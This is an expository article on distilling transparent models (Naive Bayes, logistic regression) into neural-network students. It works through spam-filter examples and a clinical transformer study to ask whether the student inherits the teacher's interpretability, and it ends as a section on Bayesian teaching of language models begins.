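# Distilling a transparent teacher into a black-box network: can interpretability carry over to the student?

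## What a transparent teacher is, and what a student could inherit from it

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is large and the student is small. In reverse distillation, the teacher is a simple model whose reasoning a person can follow line by line, and the student is a deep neural network. People may then be able to follow the network's reasoning too, depending on what exactly it has copied from the teacher.

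The standard form of the method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. An ordinary classifier learns from hard labels: this picture is a BMW, and that is all the label has to offer. A teacher's output holds more, because it spreads probability over every class. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a chance many times larger than that of being a carrot. A student that trains on these probabilities, known as soft targets, picks up how the teacher generalises. Since many of the probabilities lie too close to zero to influence training, Hinton and colleagues flatten them. They divide each class score z by a "temperature" T before turning the scores into probabilities,

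q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

with the same high T for teacher and student during training and T = 1 afterwards.

On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned about them only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

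A teacher's answers can carry a great deal. But Hinton and colleagues define the knowledge that transfers as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", to free it from any particular set of weights. This definition leaves out how the model gets from input to output. That omission is harmless when the goal is only a smaller, faster model, but it may defeat the purpose when the student is meant to be readable.

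*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes distillation broadly, as a transfer from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one. In interpretability research, the cumbersome model is usually one that people can't read. *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide by Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), lists training a "white-box" mimic among the basic ways to explain a deep network. For example, in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted a sum of curves, one for each input feature, to a neural network's scores. They graded the result separately on fidelity (how closely it matched the network) and accuracy (how well it predicted the true outcome). More recently, *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses a black box to guide a sparse linear model around one case at a time. In all this work, the readable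 model comes second, and the concern is whether it accurately describes the network that came before it. In reverse distillation, the readable model comes first, and the concern is whether it accurately describes the network trained from it.

### What makes a teacher transparent

A transparent model is one whose prediction a person can trace from inputs to output through parts that each have a stated meaning. For example, a toy spam filter starts from a score of −2, adds 3 if the email contains a link and adds 1 if the wording is urgent. The link and the urgency are attributes, which are properties of the input that people have names for. The 3 and the 1 are log-odds contributions, because the total is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of spam. An email with a link and no urgent wording scores 1, so p is about 73%. Logistic regression and Naive Bayes both add up evidence this way.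 An explicit Bayesian agent, which keeps a probability for each of its hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives, can also be inspected. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, says that most of applied Bayesian statistics could count as interpretable.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for a deep network.

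The toy filter meets all three criteria. Larger linear models often don't, and Lipton criticized the habit of calling linear models interpretable without saying in which sense. No person can simulate a linear model with thousands of features, and if the features are heavily engineered, the model's parts no longer have plain meanings. Even simple-looking weights can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed input, whose features at least mean something, so Lipton says that choosing between linear and deep models often means trading one kind of transparency for another.

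In *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation*, Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues (2020) predicted patients' outcomes from insurance claims. Their teacher was a logistic regression over 37,004 medical codes, each checked in five time windows. A penalty on the weights drove most of them to zero, which left 106 features for predicting death within six months and 2,000 for predicting surgery. Nobody can work through 2,000 terms in their head, but each term still has a plain meaning, such as "a dementia code at any time in the record", so this teacher is still decomposable, though not simulatable.

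Decomposability is the property that matters here, because a student that is a deep network loses algorithmic transparency and, in practice, simulatability. The student could still inherit the teacher's meaningful parts and the way they combine.

### Why train a black box when a readable model exists

The best reason to distill a transparent teacher into a black-box network is that the teacher may not be able to run on new data. Its inputs are attributes that someone has to supply. Experts might tag a few thousand emails for urgency, or a few thousand photographs of birds for striped wings, but nobody will tag the next million. A network that works from the raw text or pixels can still give an answer without those tags.

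Another reason is that the teacher gives the network a better starting point. Kodialam and colleagues first trained their network to match the linear model's probabilities, then trained it further on the true outcomes. They measured success by AUC, the chance (here in percent) that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who did not. For hospitalisation, the linear teacher scored 73.1, while the network scored 72.7 without the first training stage and 74.3 with it. For death and surgery, the network already beat the linear model without the first stage, and adding it raised the score by about half a point.

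The student may also handle cases that the teacher gets wrong. Kodialam and colleagues describe a woman aged 90 or older whose probability of death was 71.1% according to their network and 5.4% according to the linear model. The network had apparently connected a heart attack in 2016 with vascular disease in 2011. This is only one case, picked for illustration, but it shows that where the student improves on the teacher, their predictions differ, and the teacher's reasons for 5.4% can't explain the student's 71.1%. When the researchers used validation data to choose how much weight to keep on imitation during the later training, the chosen weight was always zero.

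Saving computation is a weaker reason for distillation. An explicit Bayesian agent that weighs a huge number of hypotheses at every step can be slow, and a network that approximates it in one pass may need much less computation. But a weighted sum already needs little, as readable models often do. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026), a readable network of logic gates needed between 2,600 and 4,600 elementary logic operations per prediction on a bank-customer dataset, depending on the variant of distillation, while the neural network that served as its teacher needed 7.67 million.

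Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues instead for simply using the readable model, and denies that accuracy requires giving up interpretability. She finds little difference in performance between deep networks and much simpler classifiers when the data are structured and the features meaningful. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the model brought much larger gains because it made it possible to find and fix errors in the data. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses little more than age and prior offences performs about as well on data from Broward County, Florida.

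Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models to exist. A finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains an interpretable model. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She concedes that building the interpretable model takes expertise and sometimes very hard computation. She also concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is harder even to define.

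Readable models match neural networks on some tabular datasets and fall far behind on others. In Suh and Jha's tests on 20 such datasets, a logic network trained without distillation matched the neural network on mushrooms (100% each) and slightly beat it on chronic kidney disease (100% against 99%). But it managed only 77.3% against 94.9% on stroke prediction, and 72.6% against 97.0% on recognising letters. These figures concern one family of readable models, which is known to be hard to train, so other readable models might close the gap. Still, they show that a readable model won't always match a neural network, even when the data is a table of named features.

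Rudin's argument is decisive when the attributes are already recorded when the decision is made and the transparent model is about as accurate as any alternative. A student would then take the same inputs and aim at the same outputs, so even a perfectly trained one would differ from its teacher only in being opaque. The argument is much weaker when the attributes must be extracted from raw input. Even then, there are alternatives to the student that are readable by design, such as the image classifiers Rudin describes, which compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, or the concept bottleneck, a network that computes its answer only from its own predicted attributes.

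### Three claims about the student

Suppose someone trains the network anyway and then says that it "works like" its teacher. They might be claiming any of the following:

- The student gives the teacher's answers.
- The student represents the teacher's attributes. Somewhere in its internal activations a quantity tracks whether the email contains a link.
- The student computes its answers from those attributes as the teacher does. The link quantity raises the score by about 3, whatever else is in the email.

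Only the claim about computation justifies presenting the teacher's breakdown of a decision as the explanation of the student's decision. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction between the information a model represents and how the model transforms and combines it to produce behaviour.

The toy filter shows why agreement on answers is weak evidence that a student computes them as its teacher does. Suppose links and urgent wording always occur together in the available emails. The teacher's score is then always −2 or 2. A student that adds 4 for a link and ignores urgency will match the teacher on every training email and on every held-out email from the same source. An urgent email without a link would reveal the difference, since the teacher puts the chance of spam at 27% and the student at 12%, but the data contain no such email.

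More varied data would fix that student, but not one that stores a table of four answers, one for each combination of link and urgency, and looks up the right one. This second student agrees with the teacher on every possible email. It even represents both attributes, since the entry it uses shows which of them the email has. But it never adds 3 for a link. To make links count for more, one would change one number in the teacher but two entries in the student's table.

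The large Rashomon set that, in Rudin's argument, makes a readable model likely to exist also makes it unlikely that training will find the teacher's version of the function. Kodialam and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unbounded width, some setting of their network's weights reproduces the linear teacher exactly. They add that training need not find it, because many other solutions are equally good. Rudin gives an example in the opposite direction, where a transparent model imitates a black box. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Since race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, an imitation can match the scores well while using features that the original does not use.

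The most vivid evidence comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). Each network in the study takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture it draws shows its behaviour on all its inputs. The teacher network drew a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and its internal structure is orderly: symmetry appears in early layers, and changing a single weight may open the skull's mouth. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture, started from random weights and trained it on the skull network's outputs. The student's picture looks identical to the original, but its internal structure is a patchwork with no symmetry until the last layer, and changes to its weights smear the image. The comparison rests largely on looking at pictures, and on a handful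 of very small networks. Still, it is a small-scale example of reverse distillation in which the student had the same architecture as a legible teacher and matched it across the full range of inputs, but did not inherit its legibility.

Depth is a further obstacle. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. On a task that requires choosing a number greater than a given one, the student kept most of the teacher's accuracy (87.3% against 94.0%), and a component in its layer 4 closely reproduced the attention pattern of the teacher's comparison component in layer 9. On a task that requires working out which of two people receives an object, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, and the teacher's mechanism was gone. Because the student failed to reproduce the teacher's answers on this second task, the result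 is little evidence about students that succeed. The number task is more encouraging because it shows that a mechanism can survive distillation, though perhaps in an unexpected layer.

Looking inside a network doesn't always reveal which algorithm it runs, either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms by interchange intervention: replacing part of the network's internal state on one input with its state on another, then checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. In distillation, we know the candidate in advance because it is the teacher's algorithm. But even if it passes this test, a different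 algorithm may fit the student just as well.

Ordinary distillation does not constrain which mechanism the student learns. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) notes that a student trained only on outputs must infer for itself how to perform the task. Richer targets seem to help. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more of the teacher's mechanism carries over when the student must also match how strongly the teacher's output responds to small changes in each input.

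## Building the teacher and choosing what it passes on

Naive Bayes and logistic regression, the simplest transparent teachers, both add up log-odds contributions from the attributes. Naive Bayes estimates each contribution separately, while logistic regression fits them all together. When attributes carry overlapping information, the two can give quite different probabilities, and a student will learn the probabilities of whichever teacher it is trained on.

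### Naive Bayes: a prior plus one term per attribute

Suppose the question is whether an email is spam, and x₁, …, xₙ record which of n attributes the email has. By Bayes' rule, the odds of spam are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio:

P(spam|x) / P(other|x) = [P(spam) / P(other)] × [P(x|spam) / P(x|other)].

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate because it needs a probability for every combination of attributes. Mitchell (2020), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, counts 2(2ⁿ − 1) of them, which comes to about 2.1 billion for 30 yes/no attributes. Naive Bayes gets around this by assuming that the attributes are independent within each class. Once we know that an email is spam, a link in it makes a mention of money neither more nor less likely. That leaves 2n probabilities, or 60 for 30 attributes. The likelihood ratio becomes a product, and taking logarithms turns the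 product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log[P(spam) / P(other)] + Σᵢ log[P(xᵢ|spam) / P(xᵢ|other)].

The first term is the prior, and every other term is the log-odds contribution of one attribute.

As an invented example, take a filter for a mailbox in which 20% of the mail is spam, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The filter uses three attributes:

| Attribute | Share of spam | Share of other mail | If present, odds × | If absent, odds × | Log-odds contribution (present / absent) |
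|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1/4 | +1.39 / −1.39 |
| Unknown sender | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1/7 | +1.10 / −1.95 |
| Mention of money | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 4/9 | +1.79 / −0.81 |

An email from an unknown sender has a link but doesn't mention money. Its odds of being spam are 0.25 × 4 × 3 × 4/9 = 1.33, which is a probability of 0.571. The factor of 4/9 lowers the odds because not mentioning money is evidence against spam. If the email did mention money, the odds would be 0.25 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 18 and the probability 0.947.

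Fitting this model is mostly counting. The 0.8 for links, for example, is the share of tagged spam that contains a link. But small counts can cause problems. If none of 40 spam emails has a certain attribute, the estimated probability of that attribute in spam is zero, and any future email with it gets a spam probability of zero, whatever else it contains. The usual remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds to each class one imaginary email with the attribute and one without it, so the estimate becomes 1/42.

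### Logistic regression: the same sum with weights fitted jointly

Each attribute is either 0 or 1, so we can move all the "absent" amounts into the constant and keep a single weight per attribute:

log-odds of spam = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

This is the formula for logistic regression. If an attribute has probability p in spam and q in other mail, its Naive Bayes weight is log(p/(1−p)) − log(q/(1−q)). This weight is a special case of a formula that *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) gives for several kinds of data. In the spam filter, the constant is −5.53 and the weights are 2.77 for a link, 3.04 for an unknown sender and 2.60 for money.

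The two forms give identical predictions but break them down differently. In the first, the absence of money lowers the score by 0.81. In the second, it contributes nothing, because the constant already includes that reduction. Anyone training a student on log-odds contributions has to pick one form and keep to it.

Logistic regression doesn't normally get its weights from p and q. It looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. No formula gives these directly, so the usual method takes many small steps. As Mitchell derives, each step changes wᵢ in proportion to

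Σ xᵢ(y − p̂),

where the sum runs over the training emails, y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the model's current prediction. The bracket is the error of the whole model, so what one attribute gains depends on what the others already explain. A Naive Bayes weight therefore describes how strongly an attribute is associated with spam on its own. A logistic regression weight describes how much the attribute shifts the score when the other attributes stay the same.

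Whether Naive Bayes or logistic regression makes the better teacher depends partly on the number of tagged examples. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that with unlimited data logistic regression does at least as well, because it finds the best linear rule and Naive Bayes is also a linear rule. But Naive Bayes can get close to the error it would reach with unlimited data after on the order of log n examples, where n is the number of attributes, while logistic regression needs on the order of n. Naive Bayes needs fewer because each of its parameters is a simple proportion, which can be estimated well from a modest sample. The result also requires that the scores seldom fall close to the decision threshold, which is likely if most attributes carry some information about the class.

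Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets. Naive Bayes tended to do better with little training data, and logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it as the training set grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it would have with more data.

Their proof covers logistic regression fitted by minimising classification errors directly, which is not how people usually fit it. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) repeats the analysis for the usual loss and still finds that logistic regression needs on the order of n examples. Terner and colleagues reran six of the original datasets and got similarly shaped curves. But in some of their simulations, Naive Bayes seemed to keep the lower error even with large samples. Those simulations used continuous measurements, for which Naive Bayes can produce curved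 boundaries that logistic regression cannot, so they may be weak evidence about yes/no attributes.

### Double counting

Independence within each class is a strong assumption, and Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Logistic Regression*, add the same attribute to a model twice to show how the assumption fails. Suppose the spam filter also records whether an email "contains a web address", which is true of exactly the emails that contain a link. The new attribute adds no information, so the probability for the example email should stay at 0.571. But Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 a second time, which raises them from 1.33 to 5.33 and the probability to 0.842. For an email without a link, it multiplies the odds by 1/4 twice, so the probability is too low.

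| Attributes present | Probability of spam | With the link counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Money | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| Link | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Unknown sender | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| Link, money | 0.462 | 0.774 |
| Unknown sender, money | 0.529 | 0.220 |
| Link, unknown sender | 0.571 | 0.842 |
| All three | 0.947 | 0.986 |

If the filter labels an email spam above 0.5, the duplicate changes the label in only two rows, which together make up about 6% of the mail. This fits Jurafsky and Martin's remark that Naive Bayes often classifies correctly even when its probabilities are inaccurate. But a student trained on soft targets learns the probabilities, so it will learn the incorrect 0.842 as readily as it would have learned 0.571, and training on more emails will only bring its output closer to 0.842.

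Partial overlap, such as that between urgent wording and a subject line in capitals, is more common than exact duplication and harder to spot. Rennie, Shih and colleagues argue in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that naive Bayes's severe assumptions harm its results on text, and they propose simple corrections.

Logistic regression can split the weight between duplicate features, which corrects the predictions but makes the weights harder to interpret. Any two weights that add up to 2.77 give the right answer. If both start at zero, they receive identical updates and end at 1.39 each. A split of 5.00 and −2.23 predicts equally well, but the negative weight makes web addresses look like evidence against spam. A penalty on large weights would rule out that split, but a student trained on the separate contributions would still learn an arbitrary division, so it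 is better to merge the duplicates before fitting anything.

Terner and colleagues propose a compromise called Smart Bayes. It multiplies each Naive Bayes term by a fitted coefficient, so ordinary Naive Bayes is the case where every coefficient is 1. Two copies of the link could then count for half each. With yes/no attributes, though, this is just logistic regression with rescaled coefficients, because each term is a constant plus a multiple of the attribute. The improvements they report on real data come from continuous measurements. They also point out that some coefficients should be negative, in which case an attribute more common in spam lowers the spam score.

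### Choosing the attributes

Real spam filters use attributes much like the invented ones. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists several from the open-source tool SpamAssassin, including mentions of millions of dollars, urgent phrases, a subject line in capitals, a low ratio of text to images, and the path the email took.

An additive teacher can only use combinations that someone has defined in advance. In a film review, "like" is a good sign and "didn't like" is a bad one, but separate weights for "didn't" and "like" can't express this reversal in general. Jurafsky and Martin describe a workaround that marks every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "like" after "didn't" becomes a separate attribute. Each such fix makes the teacher more accurate but gives people more to read.

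The opposite choice is to group many small attributes into a few broad ones. One word list marks 6,885 words as positive or negative, and a model can use just two attributes, "contains a positive word" and "contains a negative word". With plenty of representative data, this does worse than using every word, but with little data it may generalise better. A short list of attributes also helps when the teacher depends on human tagging, because people can tag them consistently.

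The student's input must also contain the attribute. Suppose the student sees the text of the email but not the sender. For an email with a link and no mention of money, the teacher's answer is 0.571 if the sender is unknown and 0.060 if the sender is known. The student can do no better than give the average over such emails, which is 0.308. Training will also reward it for picking up any wording that happens to be common among unknown senders, such as a generic greeting. The student's answers may then match the teacher's fairly well while relying on features the teacher doesn't use.

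*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) analyses a student that sees only some of its teacher's inputs. It assumes that both are generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, and that the teacher is the best possible fit. It proves that the student converges to the same weights whether it trains on the teacher's probabilities or on the true labels, though with less noise when it uses the probabilities. The teacher's extra inputs, such as the sender, therefore make training more efficient but don't give the student a better final model.

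### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the emails it rates as 70% likely to be spam should be spam. Logistic regression tends to be calibrated, and Kodialam and colleagues relied on this when they used their clinical teacher's output as a target. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, tested how much calibration matters by training students from 17 image classifiers. For two types of student, the teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%. Kim, Park and colleagues then used a temperature to make overconfident teachers less confident, which changes their probabilities but not the classes they predict. In six pairings of teacher and student, the student's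 accuracy rose by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. These gains are small, but they are better evidence that calibration matters than the correlation is, because only the teacher's confidence changed.

Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, offer an explanation of why soft targets can train a student better than hard labels. An email with a 57% chance of being spam is labelled either 1 or 0, which adds noise to the training signal. If the soft targets equal the true probabilities, a sufficiently flexible student can fit every example at once, and this noise vanishes at the optimum. If the targets contain errors, some noise returns, and soft targets are better than hard labels only if this noise is smaller than the noise from the labels.

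The analysis assumes that the teacher's errors average out to zero. Errors from double counting don't, because they always push emails with a link up and emails without one down. Morad and colleagues' results are a good reason to prefer soft targets when the teacher's errors are scattered, but they don't apply to a teacher that is consistently wrong in one direction.

A teacher also needs more than calibration. A filter that gives every email a 20% chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated in this mailbox but useless as a teacher. According to the review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a good teacher's probabilities are close to the true ones for each input, and the most accurate teacher doesn't always meet this criterion.

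Changing the temperature cannot repair double counting either, because it never changes the order of two scores. With the duplicate, an email with a link and money scores 0.774 and one with an unknown sender and money scores 0.220, although the first is actually less likely to be spam (0.462 against 0.529). The repair has to be made in the attributes or the weights.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that matching a teacher's outputs transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. A student can also be better calibrated than its teacher, as happened with an overconfident image classifier in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which used a training method called mixup.

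### What the teacher can pass on

Once the teacher exists, there are at least five things to train a student on. Here they are for the email with a link, an unknown sender and no mention of money, roughly from least to most informative:

| Target | Value for this email |
|---|---|
| Hard label | Spam |
| Soft target | 0.571 |
| Attribute values | Link: yes; unknown sender: yes; money: no |
| Log-odds contributions | Prior −1.39; link +1.39; unknown sender +1.10; money −0.81 |
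| Answers to "what if this attribute changed?" | With money: 0.947; without the link: 0.077; with a known sender: 0.060 |

**Hard labels** constrain the student least. All eight of the filter's verdicts fit the rule "an unknown sender and at least one of the other two". A student that learned this rule would match every label without weighing any evidence, and it would treat an email scored 0.529 the same as one scored 0.947.

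**Soft targets** rule that student out because they show how strong the evidence is. In image-classification experiments, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that replacing soft targets with hard labels reduced the benefit of distillation, especially with small datasets. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that soft targets can even teach a student about examples that its teacher had memorised and the student had never seen. With only two classes, however, a soft target is a single number that doesn't identify the features behind it. An email with only a link scores 0.060 and one with only a mention of money scores 0.051, so the student gets nearly the same target for two unrelated features.

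If the student were itself a weighted sum of the three attributes, soft targets for four well-chosen emails would determine its constant and all its weights. A deep network that reads raw text isn't limited to that form, so those targets don't determine which attributes it uses or how it combines them.

Attribute values, if someone has labelled them, specify what the student should recognise but not how it should use them. A network with one output for the answer and three for the attributes can get all four right and still compute the answer without using its attribute predictions.

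**Log-odds contributions** add the relative importance of the attributes. For a single email, they add less information than they seem to, since +1.39 and −1.39 are just "link" and "no link" in different units. But they change the emphasis in training. With a squared-error penalty, mistaking a known sender for an unknown one adds 3.04² = 9.3 to the penalty, wrongly predicting a mention of money adds 2.60² = 6.8, and an error on an attribute with almost no weight adds almost nothing. The student may therefore fail to learn attributes that have little weight in the teacher, even if people would like to read them. The student's answer can also disagree with the sum of its predicted contributions, unless the network's design forces them to match.

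**"What if" answers** are most useful where data are scarce. If links and unknown senders nearly always occur together, few real emails show what each one does alone, but the teacher's formula gives the answer directly. Training the student on these answers is harder. One option is to rewrite the email so that it mentions money and nothing else changes, then train the student on the new text with 0.947 as the target. This constrains how the student's own answer responds to the attribute, but a careless rewrite may also change the tone or length. The other option is to leave the email unchanged and give the student extra outputs that predict the teacher's answers to the altered cases. This avoids rewriting, but the student's main answer may not use what those outputs have learned.

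A student trained on a complete set of "what if" answers could still be looking up its answers in a table. To rule that out, training has to constrain the student's internal states as well as its outputs, for example with interchange interventions.

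## Training the student on the teacher's answers alone

The simplest way to distill a transparent teacher is to run it on many inputs and train the student to give the same answers. The attributes never appear in the training targets, so the student can learn about them only indirectly.

### A linear model teaches a transformer

Kodialam and colleagues called this method reverse distillation and used it to give a deep network a better starting point for training. The term has an unrelated meaning in anomaly detection, where a student learns to reconstruct a pretrained network's internal features, as in *Whole-slide-imaging Cancer Metastases Detection and Localization with Limited Tumorous Data* (2023).

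The clinical study used insurance records for 121,593 American patients to predict who would die, need surgery or go into hospital during a six-month period. Each record lists a patient's visits in order, with codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and the doctor's specialty. The teacher's input is limited to which codes occur in each of its five time windows. The student is a transformer, a network that processes each visit using information from the others, and it takes as input the visits themselves, up to the 512 most recent. Its final stage compares every visit with ten learned patterns, keeps the best match for each pattern and combines the ten results into one prediction.

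In the first stage of training, the student imitates the teacher. If g is the teacher's probability for a patient and f is the student's, the loss is

−c·g·log f − (1 − g)·log(1 − f),

where c is the number of patients without the outcome for each patient with it. If c were 1, the loss would be smallest at f = g. For other values of c, setting the derivative to zero gives

f/(1 − f) = c × g/(1 − g).

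So the student learns the teacher's log-odds plus a constant, log c. In the death task 1.8% of patients died, so c is about 55, and a patient whose risk of death is 1.8% according to the teacher should get 50% from the student. The constant doesn't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't affect the AUC, but it does mean the student's outputs aren't real probabilities. The second stage uses the same weighting, so the 71.1% that the final network gave the woman described earlier would correspond to a risk of about 4% if the network fitted its loss perfectly.

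The teacher's outputs don't seem to be calibrated either, although Kodialam and colleagues treat them as if they were. In the validation data, a quarter of the patients who survived scored above 0.33 on the linear model, so the average score was at least 8%. Fewer than 2% of patients died.

The second stage trains the network on the true outcomes, which replace g in the loss. Dropping the imitation loss at this stage always gave better validation results, so the teacher influences the final network only through the second stage's starting weights.

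Even so, the imitation stage helped every network they tried. The table shows the AUC in percent without and then with the imitation stage.

| Model | Death | Surgery | Hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear teacher | 83.4 | 79.2 | 73.1 |
| Main network | 85.0 → 85.6 | 82.7 → 83.1 | 72.7 → 74.3 |
| Earlier transformer (BEHRT) | 83.1 → 83.7 | 80.3 → 81.1 | 71.2 → 73.7 |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | 84.3 → 85.5 | 82.3 → 82.8 | 72.6 → 74.1 |
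| No attention | 84.3 → 85.3 | 79.9 → 81.6 | 73.2 → 74.1 |
| Simpler final stage | 83.1 → 84.2 | 81.6 → 82.4 | 72.0 → 74.2 |

The gains range from 0.4 to 2.5 points. Kodialam and colleagues think that imitation acts as soft feature selection, steering the network towards the few codes that matter. In their synthetic data, the benefit was larger when fewer features were informative. The cruder approach of giving the network only the codes that the linear model had selected did not improve on the baseline.

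Results for patient groups also suggest that the student picks up the teacher's strengths. The researchers compared hospitalisation predictions across 189 groups, each defined by a medical condition. The imitation stage made the network's positive predictions more reliable in 147 of them. In almost all of those 147 groups, the linear model had also outperformed the network trained without imitation.

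### How much of the linear model the network copied

Some setting of the network's weights reproduces the teacher, and the proof builds the teacher's inputs inside the network. Each medical code gets its own coordinate in the vector that describes a visit. The network encodes the visit's date as sines and cosines of many frequencies, and a weighted sum of enough of these approximates a step function that is 1 for visits in the last T days and 0 for earlier ones. One attention head can use this step function to collect all the codes from the last T days, which are the teacher's input for that window. With one head per window and one final-stage pattern per feature, the last layer can apply the teacher's weights.

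This construction needs at least 37,004 coordinates per visit and one pattern for every feature, but the actual network had 300 coordinates and ten patterns. It also encoded all visits more than a year old as equally distant, so it couldn't tell a 540-day window from a 720-day one, though both were candidate windows for the teacher. The proof therefore covers a much larger network of the same design, not the one the researchers trained.

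To find out what the network had learned, Kodialam and colleagues compared its predictions with the teacher's in the death task, after the imitation stage but before the second one. They used patients held out of the training data, so the network can't simply have memorised the teacher's answers. The rank correlation was 0.897, where 1 would mean that both models put the patients in the same order. Squaring the correlation gives 0.80, so the teacher's ranking doesn't account for about a fifth of the variation in the student's.

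They also looked for the teacher's features inside the network. They recorded whether each unit in a late layer was positive or negative for each test patient, then correlated these signs with every feature that had a non-zero weight in the teacher. They matched each unit to the feature with the highest correlation. The table shows how many different features matched at least one unit.

| | Death | Surgery | Hospitalisation |
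|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the teacher | 106 | 2,000 | 1,009 |
| Matched without the imitation stage | 41 (39%) | 52 (3%) | 43 (4%) |
| Matched after imitation | 71 (67%) | 86 (4%) | 161 (16%) |
| Matched after the second stage | 71 (67%) | 69 (3%) | 144 (14%) |

These counts are puzzling because each unit has only one match, so the ten units that feed the last layer could match at most ten features. The researchers may have used the 300 numbers that enter the final stage, which would fit one of their descriptions of the method. The appendix also suggests a wider layer by referring to the "top 10,000 correlations" in the death task. Ten units and 106 features make only 1,060 pairs, while 300 units make 31,800. But the paper doesn't explain how to get a single value per patient from numbers that differ between visits.

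If the layer did have 300 units, it could match no more than 15% of the teacher's 2,000 surgery features, so the low percentage for surgery partly reflects the size of the teacher. Imitation raised the raw counts, which are easier to compare, by about two-thirds for death and surgery and almost fourfold for hospitalisation. Hospitalisation is also where imitation most improved the main network's accuracy. The counts stayed well above their starting level after the second stage, even though nothing in that stage rewarded keeping the teacher's features.

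The matches are loose. Every unit is matched to the feature it correlates with most, however weakly, which is why even a network that never saw the teacher "matches" 39% of the features for death. After imitation, one unit had a correlation of 0.487 with hearing loss, but also 0.414 with dementia and 0.400 with Alzheimer's disease, so it may track something broader, such as frailty in old age. Another unit is more specific: it had a correlation of 0.556 with coronary atherosclerosis, and its next-best matches included heart failure and another code for coronary atherosclerosis. Without imitation, the best unit for atherosclerosis reached only 0.399 and correlated more strongly with a code for hospital care. Imitating the teacher apparently made some units more specific, though correlation alone can't show that the network uses them as the teacher uses its features.

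### A Bayesian agent teaches language models

A linear model gives one answer per patient, but a Bayesian agent revises its answers as evidence arrives, so a student imitating the agent must learn how to respond to evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn this from a simulated flight-booking assistant.

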